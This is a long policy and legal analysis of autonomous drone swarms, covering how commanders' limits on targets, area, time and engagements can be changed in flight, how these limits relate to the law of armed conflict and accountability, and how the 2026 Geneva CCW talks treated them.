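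The Golden Horde bombs also received a new target by radio in their last test, but the group's software still had to determine how to act on the message. With a Tomahawk, people can pick the missile as well as the target, partly because they have time. NAVAIR's *Tactical Tomahawk Takes Flight* describes an early 550-mile test flight that included a change of target. At the missile's speed, a flight of that length takes about an hour, while a glide bomb is in the air for only minutes. No one could redirect a Tomahawk if jamming cut its satellite link.

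### The same strike at a different time

An authorized strike can still be more dangerous to civilians than the one the commander had in mind. Byrnes describes two ways of giving a Tomahawk a new target. In a "retarget", an operator plans a new flight path. In an "aimpoint update", which is faster, the missile flies straight to the new location from wherever it is, without regard for terrain, known threats or airspace control measures. After an aimpoint update, the missile may therefore cross ground that nobody has checked. People along the route can die too, as the crash of the drone on its way to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia showed.

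Timing can matter even more. Suppose a listed howitzer stands 30 metres from a road, and fragments from a drone's warhead are dangerous out to 50 metres. A car at 48 kilometres an hour crosses the 80 metres of road within that range in six seconds. Early in the mission, one car passes every ten minutes, so the chance that a car is within range at impact is about 1%. Half an hour later, when people are driving to work and five cars pass each minute, the chance is about 39%.

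If the planner moves this gun from first place to last, only the order of attack changes. The gun is still on the list and the strike still falls within the 40 minutes, so the retasking passes the test, even though the risk to people on the road is nearly 40 times as high.

Even swapping two drones can change the risk, because a drone that misses its target may hit whatever lies behind it. If there are houses just west of a targeted gun, an attack from the east endangers them more than one from the north, and the replacement drone may be in the east.

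The commander can deal with this by adding conditions to each target. The order might allow an attack on gun 4 only in the first 15 minutes and only from the north. This shrinks the set *A* so that it excludes changes to a worse time or direction. However, more guns survive, because a replacement drone may not get round to the north before the 15 minutes are up. The commander also has to foresee which conditions will matter, and staff who can predict the morning traffic may not predict a column of refugees.

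### One operator for a mixed group

The Pentagon's main effort in 2026 to make retasking easier is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software to let one person direct a mixed group of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched a $100 million prize challenge for it on 13 January with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The software would turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for the machines (DIU, 2026). The warfare group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wants people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. He also wants the human, whom he calls "the ethical decision maker", always to understand what the system is doing and why.

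Orders in plain language are quick to give, but they can leave the limits unclear. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a sample order from the guidance to companies, in which vehicles hold their position and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A soldier would know from the situation, or would ask, whether a lorry counts as a threat and whether to shoot, follow or report it, but software needs stored answers to both questions. Without them, nobody can tell which strikes the order allows, so nobody can test whether a later change stays within it.

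OpenAI is working with two of the companies in the competition. Its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no targeting authority, according to two people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). This division is sensible, but a translation error can still change the limits. If "the guns north of the road" becomes "the guns near the road", the group receives a wider order than the operator gave. The operator could catch the mistake if the program showed the resulting zone, target types and number of attacks on a map before sending the order.

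Under the guidance, the software must also show operators realistically which vehicles they can reach when links break, "preventing false assumptions of control". If the commander cancels an attack, a screen that reads only "order sent" would be dangerous, because some drones may not have received the order. The commander needs to see, for example, that nine drones have confirmed it and three have not.

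On 19 November 2026 the department announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department will publish the results when the challenge is complete, so there are no official figures yet on how often the software misinterprets an order.

Descriptions of such systems can also be unclear about who picks the targets. A Pentagon video of the January 2026 live-fire test in Florida shows one lead drone and three attack drones, and the narrator says that the lead drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. By Work's distinction, the system would be autonomous if the narrator is right and semi-autonomous if Auterion is right. Auterion's version is more credible,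 since a company selling autonomy has little reason to understate it.

The same uncertainty applies to LUCAS, an attack drone copied from an Iranian design, which US forces have used against Iran. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) quotes Shield AI, which is supplying software for groups of these drones, as saying they will adapt together "based on warfighter input" and also "sense, decide, and act independently". Those phrases could describe software that only swaps approved targets or software that finds its own.

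CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which assigns targets across a group, and determines when and what to strike, can itself "select and engage" targets in the sense of US policy. The argument is strong when people approve only a class of target, such as howitzers, because the software then determines which howitzers the group attacks. It is weaker when people have chosen each howitzer on a list and the software only divides them among the drones.

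### Changing the target profile in flight

Swarm Forge, the Pentagon competition in which drones proposed attacking white pickups, goes further than the orchestrator. The Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2026) describes the competition's aim as autonomous systems "under meaningful human command". *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) lists AeroVironment, Anduril and Lockheed Martin AI among the companies chosen for the second event.

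The call for proposals asked for groups of at least four drones that could find and attack targets from start to finish with "minimal operator intervention". It also asked for "in-field learning", the ability "to adjust confidence thresholds and classification types" during a mission, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm 'crucible'* (2026). Adding a classification type could open a new type of target to attack. Adjusting the confidence threshold can have much the same effect, even though it looks like a technical detail.

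In the earlier calculation, the zone held six howitzers and 300 other objects. The software matched 90% of the howitzers and 2% of the other objects, so 47% of its matches were right. Suppose someone lowers the match threshold in flight because the drones are finding too few howitzers. The software now matches 95% of the howitzers and 5% of the other objects, which gives 5.7 true matches and 15 false ones, so only 28% of its matches are right.

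The order still reads "any self-propelled howitzer", but the group may now attack tractors that the software would have passed over a minute earlier. The test therefore has to cover what the software will accept as a howitzer as well as the wording of the order. Raising the threshold for the same detector is safe by this standard because it only removes matches.

The call for proposals asked for "dynamic operator control" of the recognition software and behaviour that adapts to the surroundings, so either a person or the drones might make such a change. US Special Operations Command has also shown interest in changing the area limit. Its *SDK Integration Assessment Criteria* lists "Dynamic Geozones" as an interest for future work, though not for current selection, and the name suggests boundaries that can move during a mission.

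To keep the original limits in force, a commander would have to approve a specific version of the detector and a minimum threshold along with the target type. The separate device that arms the warhead could then check the version and threshold before each attack, and keep the warhead unarmed if either had changed without the commander's approval.

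## Does approving a zone and a target type satisfy the law of armed conflict?

A drone group can stay within every limit its commander set and still carry out an illegal strike. Approving a zone and a target type satisfies the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, only if the commander has good reason to expect that every strike the approval allows will be lawful. Whether the commander has good reason depends on what is in the zone, how quickly that changes and whether anyone can stop the drones.

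### What the law requires of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four duties matter most for the commander who releases 12 drones against howitzers.

| Duty | Article | In the howitzer example |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military | 57(2)(a)(i) | Staff need good reason to believe that whatever the software matches will be an enemy gun |
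| Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | The commander weighs the value of destroying a gun against the danger to people near it |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm would be excessive | 57(2)(b) | Someone stops the drones if refugees enter the zone |
| Do not treat separate targets in a populated area as one | 51(5)(a) | Three guns in different streets do not make the whole village a target |

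The United States is not a party to the treaty. However, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), pairs most of these duties with rules of customary law, which bind states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The ICRC is the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of armed conflict.

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Howitzers, tanks and warships contribute by their nature. A civilian lorry contributes only while it is carrying troops or supplies, so a commander can't safely approve "lorries" as a target class 40 minutes ahead. Even a howitzer is no longer a military objective once destroying it offers no advantage, for example because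 an earlier strike has wrecked it.

The rule on separate targets is harder to apply to a drone group. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), leaves two readings open. The rule might stop a commander from programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets in one mission without further human guidance, or it might allow this if the targets belong to one larger, coherent objective.

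The rule is aimed at area bombardment, which also destroys whatever lies between the targets. Drones that hit three guns with small warheads leave the houses between the guns standing, so attacking all three in one mission doesn't seem to break the rule. A commander would come closer to breaking it by approving the whole village in a single judgement, without checking what is next to each gun.

### Civilians inside the line

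Boulanin and colleagues write that some states presume that any person or object in a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", is a legitimate target. US kill box doctrine does not support this, and Additional Protocol I presumes the opposite. In case of doubt, it treats a person as a civilian, and an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house, as a civilian object. Even if a hill is a military objective because of its location, a tractor crossing it does not become one just by being there.

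Location is still useful evidence. A vehicle with a long barrel is more likely to be an enemy gun if it is ten kilometres behind the enemy's front line. The zone can therefore help verify a target, but it can't replace verification.

The law of naval warfare treats zones in much the same way. In 1982 Britain declared an exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands and warned that it would regard any ship or aircraft there without permission as hostile. A British submarine then sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone. The decision is still controversial, but the cruiser was a military objective whether it was inside or outside the zone, and a hospital ship would have been protected in either place. Under the San Remo Manual (1994), a restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval experts, a state cannot escape its duties by declaring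 a zone.

An exclusion zone warns civilians because the state announces it, so ships can stay away. A commander hunting howitzers would be unlikely to announce the zone, because the enemy would then move the guns. The Protocol requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and the need for surprise is the usual reason for not warning them.

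Minefields show what else can protect people inside a boundary. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires armies to record where they lay mines and includes rules on fencing, monitoring and limiting how long mines stay active. The record mainly helps whoever clears the mines later, while the fence protects people until then. A drone group's zone is recorded exactly, as a stored polygon, but has no fence. Its advantage over a minefield is that it expires after 40 minutes. The 1907 Hague convention on sea mines set a similar limit by requiring drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour of their users losing control of them.

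Even a fence may not be a sufficient precaution. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) describes a minefield that Turkish security forces laid around their station, on a village's grazing land. They fenced it, put up signs and warned the villagers. A boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep inside and lost a leg, and the European Court of Human Rights found the precautions "clearly insufficient".

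The court applied human rights law, which restricts lethal force more tightly than the law of armed conflict does, so the judgment doesn't settle what a commander may do in battle. But it shows that people have ordinary reasons to cross even a line they know about. Brehm notes that defectors and at least one South Korean civilian have crossed the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, despite its fortifications and thousands of guards.

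### One attack or six?

Most of the duties apply to an "attack", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition doesn't specify when an attack begins or ends. This matters little for a rifle shot, but it matters more for a drone group, which may make six strikes over 40 minutes after a single decision to launch.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, treats an attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon. From then on, anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if no sensor has detected it yet. The idea comes from a 1982 survey of military lawyers about mines.

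Others hold that the attack begins later, when the weapon detects or selects a particular target, which makes each strike a separate attack. Brehm points out that this would require so much human control over each strike that almost no room would remain for autonomous weapons. She also sees a danger in treating the whole release as one attack, since the number and circumstances of the strikes may be unknown when it begins.

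The ICRC combines the two approaches. It counts each engagement as a separate attack but holds that all of them begin at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can judge them.

| Reading | Number of attacks in the example | What the commander must do |
|---|---|---|
| The whole release is one attack | 1 | Judge the release once, before launch |
| Each strike is an attack that begins when the drone selects a target | Up to 6 | Keep a person in contact to judge each strike as it happens |
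| Each strike is an attack that begins at activation (ICRC) | Up to 6 | Judge every possible strike before launch |

Suppose five of the guns stand in empty fields and the sixth is beside a farmhouse with a family of four inside. If the release counts as one attack, the commander weighs four likely deaths against the military advantage of destroying all six guns. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs those deaths against the advantage of destroying the sixth gun alone. The law sets no ratio of deaths to guns, but a commander could reasonably find four deaths acceptable for destroying six guns and excessive for destroying one.

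Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that the military advantage must be judged from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve a common purpose, such as attacks on several radars in one air-defence network, as long as the whole attack is a finite event with defined limits. Six listed guns from one battery would qualify, but a howitzer from another unit that drove into the zone would qualify less clearly. This is a legal reason to prefer a list of specific targets to a target class.

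The United States argued in 2019 that firing a weapon may be only one part of an attack, and that merely activating one may not be an attack at all. The commander would still have to make a judgement before launch, because the duties in Article 57 fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC's reading seems the most workable because it places the judgement at a time when somebody can make it and keeps a bad strike from being overlooked among five easy ones.

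Changing the orders while the drones are in flight may start a new attack. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a user altering the target profile. They note that a new attack presumably needs a new legal assessment, while resuming a suspended attack may not. If the commander adds a rocket launcher to the howitzer mission, someone therefore has to consider what is around the launcher. Swapping two drones between approved guns is less likely to need a new assessment, unless it changes the danger to people nearby.

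### How quickly does the judgement go stale?

Limits on area and time make an advance judgement possible. A commander can study 20 square kilometres of farmland for civilians, but not a whole province, and can predict the next 40 minutes better than the next week. *Taming Killer Robots* (Cook, 2019), a paper by a US Air Force lawyer, summarizes the views of legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who take this argument furthest. In their view, even a weapon that can't tell a civilian from a soldier can be lawful in some places, because a human has already made the decision about civilian harm by choosing where to release it.

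The judgement behind an approval may be right at launch but wrong by the time of the strike. Suppose a surveillance drone finds no civilian vehicles in the zone, but they enter at random at an average rate of six an hour. The chance that none arrives is e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the rate and *t* is the time. Over five minutes, an average of half a vehicle arrives and the chance of none is 61%, but over 40 minutes the average rises to four and the chance of none falls to 2%.

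The rates below are invented, but they show how much depends on the place.

| Place | Civilian vehicles entering | Chance of none in 5 minutes | Chance of none in 40 minutes | Longest window with a 95% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 1 every 10 hours | 99% | 94% | 31 minutes |
| Trench line | 1 every 2 hours | 96% | 72% | 6 minutes |
| Farmland with a road | 6 an hour | 61% | 2% | 31 seconds |
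| Town | 1 a minute | Under 1% | Practically zero | 3 seconds |

A commander could rely on the original assessment of the area for about half an hour in the desert, but in the town it would be out of date before a drone had flown a hundred metres. The 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues also concludes, without a similar calculation, that users can rely on their planning assumptions where no civilians are present, but also need tighter limits and live supervision where civilians are concentrated.

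The main problem on a trench line is that soldiers can become protected too, which a vehicle count doesn't capture. The law forbids attacks on anyone who has surrendered or is defenceless because of wounds, and the ICRC stresses that this can happen within seconds. States have no agreed signal for surrender. Some regard a white flag as surrender, while others take it as a request to talk. This problem matters more for an order as broad as the one reported near Bakhmut than for an order to attack howitzers.

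Civilian vehicles entering a zone after its approval don't necessarily make the approval out of date, because they may not be harmed. If the software wrongly matches 2% of civilian vehicles, there is about an 8% chance that it wrongly matches at least one of four arrivals. The law also doesn't require a zone to stay empty. If a commander expected about four vehicles and judged the release acceptable anyway, their arrival doesn't show that the judgement was wrong. Under the ICRC's reading, the advance judgement has to cover all reasonably foreseeable changes, which include steady traffic.

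Real traffic is less regular than the formula assumes. Civilians fleeing an attack travel together, so a road may stay empty for hours and then carry 200 people at once. The commander can learn little about such surges from an average rate, yet they are the changes that can do the most to make a strike unlawful.

Some releases would be unlawful even if nothing changed. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the earlier calculation with 300 other objects in the zone, the software made six false matches on average, so by that standard the release would be unlawful at launch. With matches restricted to the listed guns' last known positions, the average was 0.06, and the commander would have a much stronger case that the release was lawful.

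### Does someone have to be able to stop it?

The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest for a drone group to meet without a radio link. The ICRC argues that this duty shows that instructions given before an attack are not a sufficient precaution alone. It also argues that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse a commander from taking a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. If a pilot could reach the same guns with a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't cut off, the commander may have to use that drone instead.

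Some governments argue that the law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues report that these governments think a general duty of live supervision could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. Cook similarly argues that a proposed standard of human control, which would require a way to abort every attack, would also rule out the sling and stone if taken literally.

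This is a strong objection to requiring a recall button on every weapon, but it applies better to short flights than to long ones. At six vehicles an hour, there is a 64% chance that none enters during the four and a half minutes that a HARM anti-radar missile is in the air, but only a 2% chance that none enters during the 40-minute release.

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law may not demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons that people operate. By that standard, a drone group's 40-minute search should be compared with a crewed aircraft's patrol. The aircraft's crew keeps watching the ground until it releases a weapon, even if its radio has failed, and can hold fire if refugees appear. A drone group needs some substitute for this, such as a sensor that blocks a strike when people are nearby, or permission that expires unless the commander renews it.

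States and experts disagree more deeply about whether software could ever take over the legal judgement itself. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some see this as a technical question, to be settled by how well the software performs in a given setting, while others hold that only people can decide whether harm is "excessive" because that is a value judgement.

A commander can avoid part of this dispute with a strict rule, such as "do not attack if anyone other than the gun's crew is within 50 metres". The software then has to detect people rather than judge how many civilian deaths destroying the gun would justify. It would still have to tell the gun's crew from a farmer, and it couldn't see a family inside a house.

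### Cook's three factors

Cook accepts that existing law does not ban autonomous weapons but thinks it is not enough to govern them. He proposes that lawyers also check whether a weapon is under "meaningful human control" and offers three factors for deciding this.

Time is the period between the moment when a person can no longer abort or divert the weapon and the weapon's last possible strike. Geography covers the size of the area and what it contains, so a large stretch of open sea may be safer than a few city blocks. Discernment is how carefully the weapon checks before striking. It ranges from low, for a mine that anyone can set off, to high, for a drone that looks for one particular target and strikes only if the expected harm to others is within limits that a person has set.

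Lawyers would assess the factors together, and a weapon that did badly on one or two would have to do very well on the rest. An anti-personnel mine does badly on time and discernment and would usually fail. The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, does well because it flies for only a few minutes, thousands of feet up, against a target the crew has designated. Cook places a planned submarine-hunting vessel between the two because it could spend up to 90 days at sea without human contact. He suggests it would do better if it checked in regularly, patrolled a smaller area or had a narrower target profile.

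The traffic calculation supports the idea that one factor can make up for another. Moving from farmland to desert cuts the arrival rate by a factor of 60, so the commander can rely on the same judgement for 60 times as long. But discernment can compensate only for the errors it addresses. A detector that never mistakes a tractor for a howitzer does not protect a family sitting next to a real howitzer unless it also detects people.

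In the howitzer example, the test would probably favour a mission against six listed guns in a desert and reject a search for any howitzer in a town. It gives no clear answer for farmland, because Cook sets no thresholds or weights. He concedes that states could exploit this vagueness, but replies that the rule on excessive harm is just as vague and that courts are used to balancing several factors. That is fair, though a commander may have to balance them in minutes rather than the months a court has.

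Those who think existing law is sufficient have a good answer to Cook as well. Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman, whose work Cook also summarizes, argue that the same weapon can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. A commander who releases drones with poor target detection over a crowded town already violates the rules, so an additional test would change nothing. But states disagree about what those rules require when nobody can call the drones back, which is partly why the ICRC wants a treaty.

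### Who is responsible for a wrong strike?

Suppose the commander has recent pictures of open farmland, a detector that has passed its tests and good reason to expect almost no traffic. In the 25th minute, a drone mistakes a tractor towing a long irrigation pipe for a howitzer and kills the farmer.

The software can't be guilty of a crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, applies only to human beings. Convicting the commander of a war crime would require a serious violation and a guilty state of mind, which under the Rome Statute generally means knowledge and intent. An honest mistake based on good information doesn't meet that standard. Commanders can also be liable for failing to control their subordinates, but only when those subordinates commit crimes, which software can't do.

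The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and must make full reparation for them. But the farmer's death doesn't by itself prove a violation, because an attack's legality depends on what the attackers could reasonably expect beforehand. Nobody may be legally responsible for the death, as can also happen when a pilot makes a reasonable mistake.

The difference is how many people contributed to the mistake. Engineers chose the training pictures, testers decided which farm machines to try, and staff set the match threshold. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts want one person, usually the commander who authorizes the launch, to be responsible for the weapon's use. Other states and experts would share responsibility along the chain of command, as armed forces already do for many targeting decisions. Critics of sharing responsibility fear that each person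 could then blame the others.

Making the commander responsible for the release seems the better starting point, because only the commander decides to use a particular weapon at a particular place and time. Anyone who hid a problem should still be held responsible. If testers knew that the detector confused irrigation pipes with gun barrels and left this out of their report, the commander's judgement was reasonable only because the testers withheld that information. If they did report it and the commander launched over farmland anyway, the commander would have a much weaker defence.

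Investigators can separate these cases only if they know what each person had been told. According to Boulanin and colleagues, using a weapon is lawful only if its operation and effects can be traced back to particular people. The explosion may have destroyed the drone's log, so the force needs to keep the approved limits, the pictures of the zone, the test results and the detector version somewhere else. Once investigators have traced the death to the irrigation pipe, the commander can no longer call the same mistake unforeseeable if it happens on the next release.

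## Which governments accept these limits as rules?

No treaty yet requires governments to limit where and when every autonomous weapon can operate, or how many attacks it can make. The United States sets limits on time and area in an internal policy, which it can change without other countries' agreement. Diplomats in Geneva worked for three years on a text that at one stage covered all five parts of an authorization. In November 2026 they put off deciding whether the eventual text will be legally binding.

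### What the Pentagon requires of itself

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs how US forces develop and use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that US officials hold that the judgment needed depends on the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon.

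The directive is more specific about time and place. Under the 2012 edition, testing and training had to give confidence that a weapon would complete its engagements in the time its commander and operator intended. The 2023 edition added the geographic area and other relevant constraints. A weapon that can't stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

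One of the commander's 12 drones might find a howitzer in the 39th minute but need two minutes to reach it. Someone could extend the window over a working link, but if the link is jammed, the drone has to give up the attack.

The directive sets no numerical limits, however. The weapon must operate as the commander intended, so a commander can meet this requirement whether the group is meant to search a whole province for a week or 20 square kilometres for 40 minutes. The directive also does not separately require a cap on the number of engagements, though a commander could treat one as a relevant constraint.

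The 2012 edition also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that, if the communications link failed or deteriorated, the weapon would engage only targets that an authorized person had already selected. In the list version of the howitzer mission, the drones could therefore go on attacking the six listed guns after losing contact, but they could not replace a missing gun with a seventh.

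Even if later editions keep this rule, it would not restrain weapons assigned a class of target, such as howitzers. These weapons select which howitzers to attack, so they are autonomous with or without a communications link. The main check on them is a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, so the deadline fell no later than 28 September. The government had published no new edition by late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese summary of a Washington Post report. The administration is therefore already rewriting the document that contains the American limits on time and area.

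### A draft that covered all five parts

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They first took up autonomous weapons in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties' expert group had agreed by 2023, in a non-binding report, that states should limit target types, duration and geographical scope where necessary.

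From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had the more ambitious task of drafting "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a rolling text that he revised during the talks. The version dated 18 December, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), closely matches the five parts of an authorization.

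| Part of the authorization | What states should do under the December draft | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limit the types of targets, and restrict use to "military objects" | III.7.B and E |
| Area | Limit the geographical scope, and keep the system within "a defined perimeter" | III.7.B and E |
| Time window | Limit the duration | III.7.B |
| Maximum engagements | Limit how many engagements the system can carry out autonomously | III.7.B |
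| Who may change these | Ensure the system can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | III.7.C |

Even in this form the limits were loose. The draft used "should", and it set no maximum area or duration, so a perimeter around a province would still have counted as defined.

Clause III.7.C was the most open to argument because the draft did not define "significantly" or "mission parameters". It expressly covered changes made through machine learning during the mission, so it could have applied to the drones the Pentagon asked for in its Swarm Forge competition, which would be able to adjust their confidence thresholds in the field. In the earlier calculation, lowering the threshold cut the share of correct matches from 47% to 28%. It would be hard to call that change insignificant, so a person would have had to intervene.

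The clause would not have stopped a group from following a preloaded rule such as "if a listed gun is missing, attack any other howitzer". Because a person had approved that rule before launch, the drones could switch targets in flight without changing their parameters. The clause also required only "human intervention", which a junior operator could supply. The commander's authorization is stricter, since only the commander may change it.

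Under another clause, III.7.D, states were to ensure that people could deactivate a system in time "and/or" that it had a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. A drone with a dead radio could comply if it had a working timer to disable it, so the draft did not require that people be able to deactivate every weapon remotely.

### The number of engagements drops out

By the summer of 2026, paragraph 36 of the group's draft report contained most of these measures. In Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty listed limits on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements, along with assurances that only a human could change the system's target and mission parameters. She urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form.

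During that final week the chair circulated further suggestions, which moved the measures to paragraph 38 and removed the reference to the number of engagements. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records the Red Cross (ICRC) asking for the reference to be restored. The ICRC said Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had made the same request that morning, and rejected the view that the phrase merely duplicated the limit on the scale of an operation.

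The howitzer example supports the ICRC's position. With the zone and the software unchanged, a cap of six engagements roughly halved the expected number of wrong strikes. Area and time limits don't have this effect because they don't restrict how many times the group may attack within them.

Delegates also disagreed about how binding the wording should be. Bangladesh objected that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options. The ICRC confirmed that two of the measures required only that a user be able to do the things listed, and argued that the text should therefore not be weakened further. Under the "can" wording, a drone with a geofence function complies even if nobody switches the function on, whereas a requirement to limit the area would oblige a commander to draw a zone.

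Canada took the opposite view from Bangladesh. Its delegate said the measures should depend on context and that Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. On that reading, a state could choose a time limit for one weapon and a zone for another without having to apply both.

### What the group adopted on 4 September

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus late on 4 September. Hours earlier, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorized beforehand. A provision on mission parameters was therefore still in the text that evening. Turkey's reading would allow the preloaded rule about missing howitzers and would let a drone group choose its own targets from an approved class.

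The last session was held in private. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats got several provisions deleted, including requirements that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users consider ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the same report, puts most emphasis on the deletion of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI.

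A duty to review each target before a strike, applied literally, would have ruled out the class version of the howitzer mission under jamming, because nobody could look at a gun that the drones had just found. A human check on the approved list or class before launch would fit the rest of the text much more easily. The summaries of the Post's report do not make clear which of these the deleted words required.

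The summaries also do not list the limits on target type, area or duration among the deletions. This is only weak evidence that those limits survived in their earlier wording, since the summaries give examples, not a full list of changes. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought many changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". He said it still required control and human judgment and specified measures for exercising them.

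The adopted wording on what counts as an autonomous weapon is clearer. Paragraph 25, quoted in the lawyer Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", where this results in loss of life and no human operating the system intervenes.

Before adoption, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of a related phrase, "specific group of targets". It means a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If they give the system only a class and it determines which objects to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. The six listed howitzers are therefore a specific group, while "any self-propelled howitzer" is a class. Robert Work made much the same distinction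 when describing US policy.

In den Bosch also said that the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Drones that can hunt any howitzer keep that ability when a commander loads a list of six. One government could therefore argue that the group remains an autonomous weapon on the narrower mission, while another could argue that the list takes it outside the text.

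Sari finds another problem with networked weapons. Earlier drafts required their components to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted wording requires only that they operate together. In the commander's group, an unarmed scout or a relay drone could count as part of the weapon because it might help to find a target. States might then have to give that drone the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. The set of drones that forms the weapon could also change during the flight, as one scout drops out and another takes over.

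### Why some governments resist fixed limits

According to the Lieber Institute article, the United States mainly argues that existing law already demands human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards could hold forces back against enemies who accept none, and that people remain accountable for the weapons they design and use. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, who wrote the article, are fairly sympathetic to this flexibility but warn that without stronger safeguards the American standard could become "more formal than substantive".

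A single threshold would work badly because a system that shoots down incoming drones may need less live human input than a loitering munition over a city. But the December draft did not set one. The ICRC pointed out in September that the measures gave no maximum area or period and left the details to each case. The American objection is therefore stronger against a future treaty that sets numerical limits than against a duty to choose some limit before each mission.

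Russia told the September preparatory meeting that existing law applies in full to weapons with AI. It saw no convincing case for more restrictions and argued that such weapons could make attacks less harmful. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form this takes. That would let a government treat approving a zone of any size as sufficient control.

Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, was mainly concerned that the report might create new duties for it or imply that the wording reflected customary law. It also said that control need not mean constant, direct supervision and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. It still joined the consensus, on the understanding that the report did not change Turkey's obligations.

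Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might take it to require ongoing control over a system in operation. It preferred "control and human judgment", and said people can exercise judgment through design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain supported the change. In the new order, "human" no longer describes "control", so the phrase allows for control through software, such as a geofence, with human judgment confined to setting it.

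A proposal from Ireland would have required that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. The most concrete objection came from Singapore, whose delegate replied that incoming threats may reach an air-defence system within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

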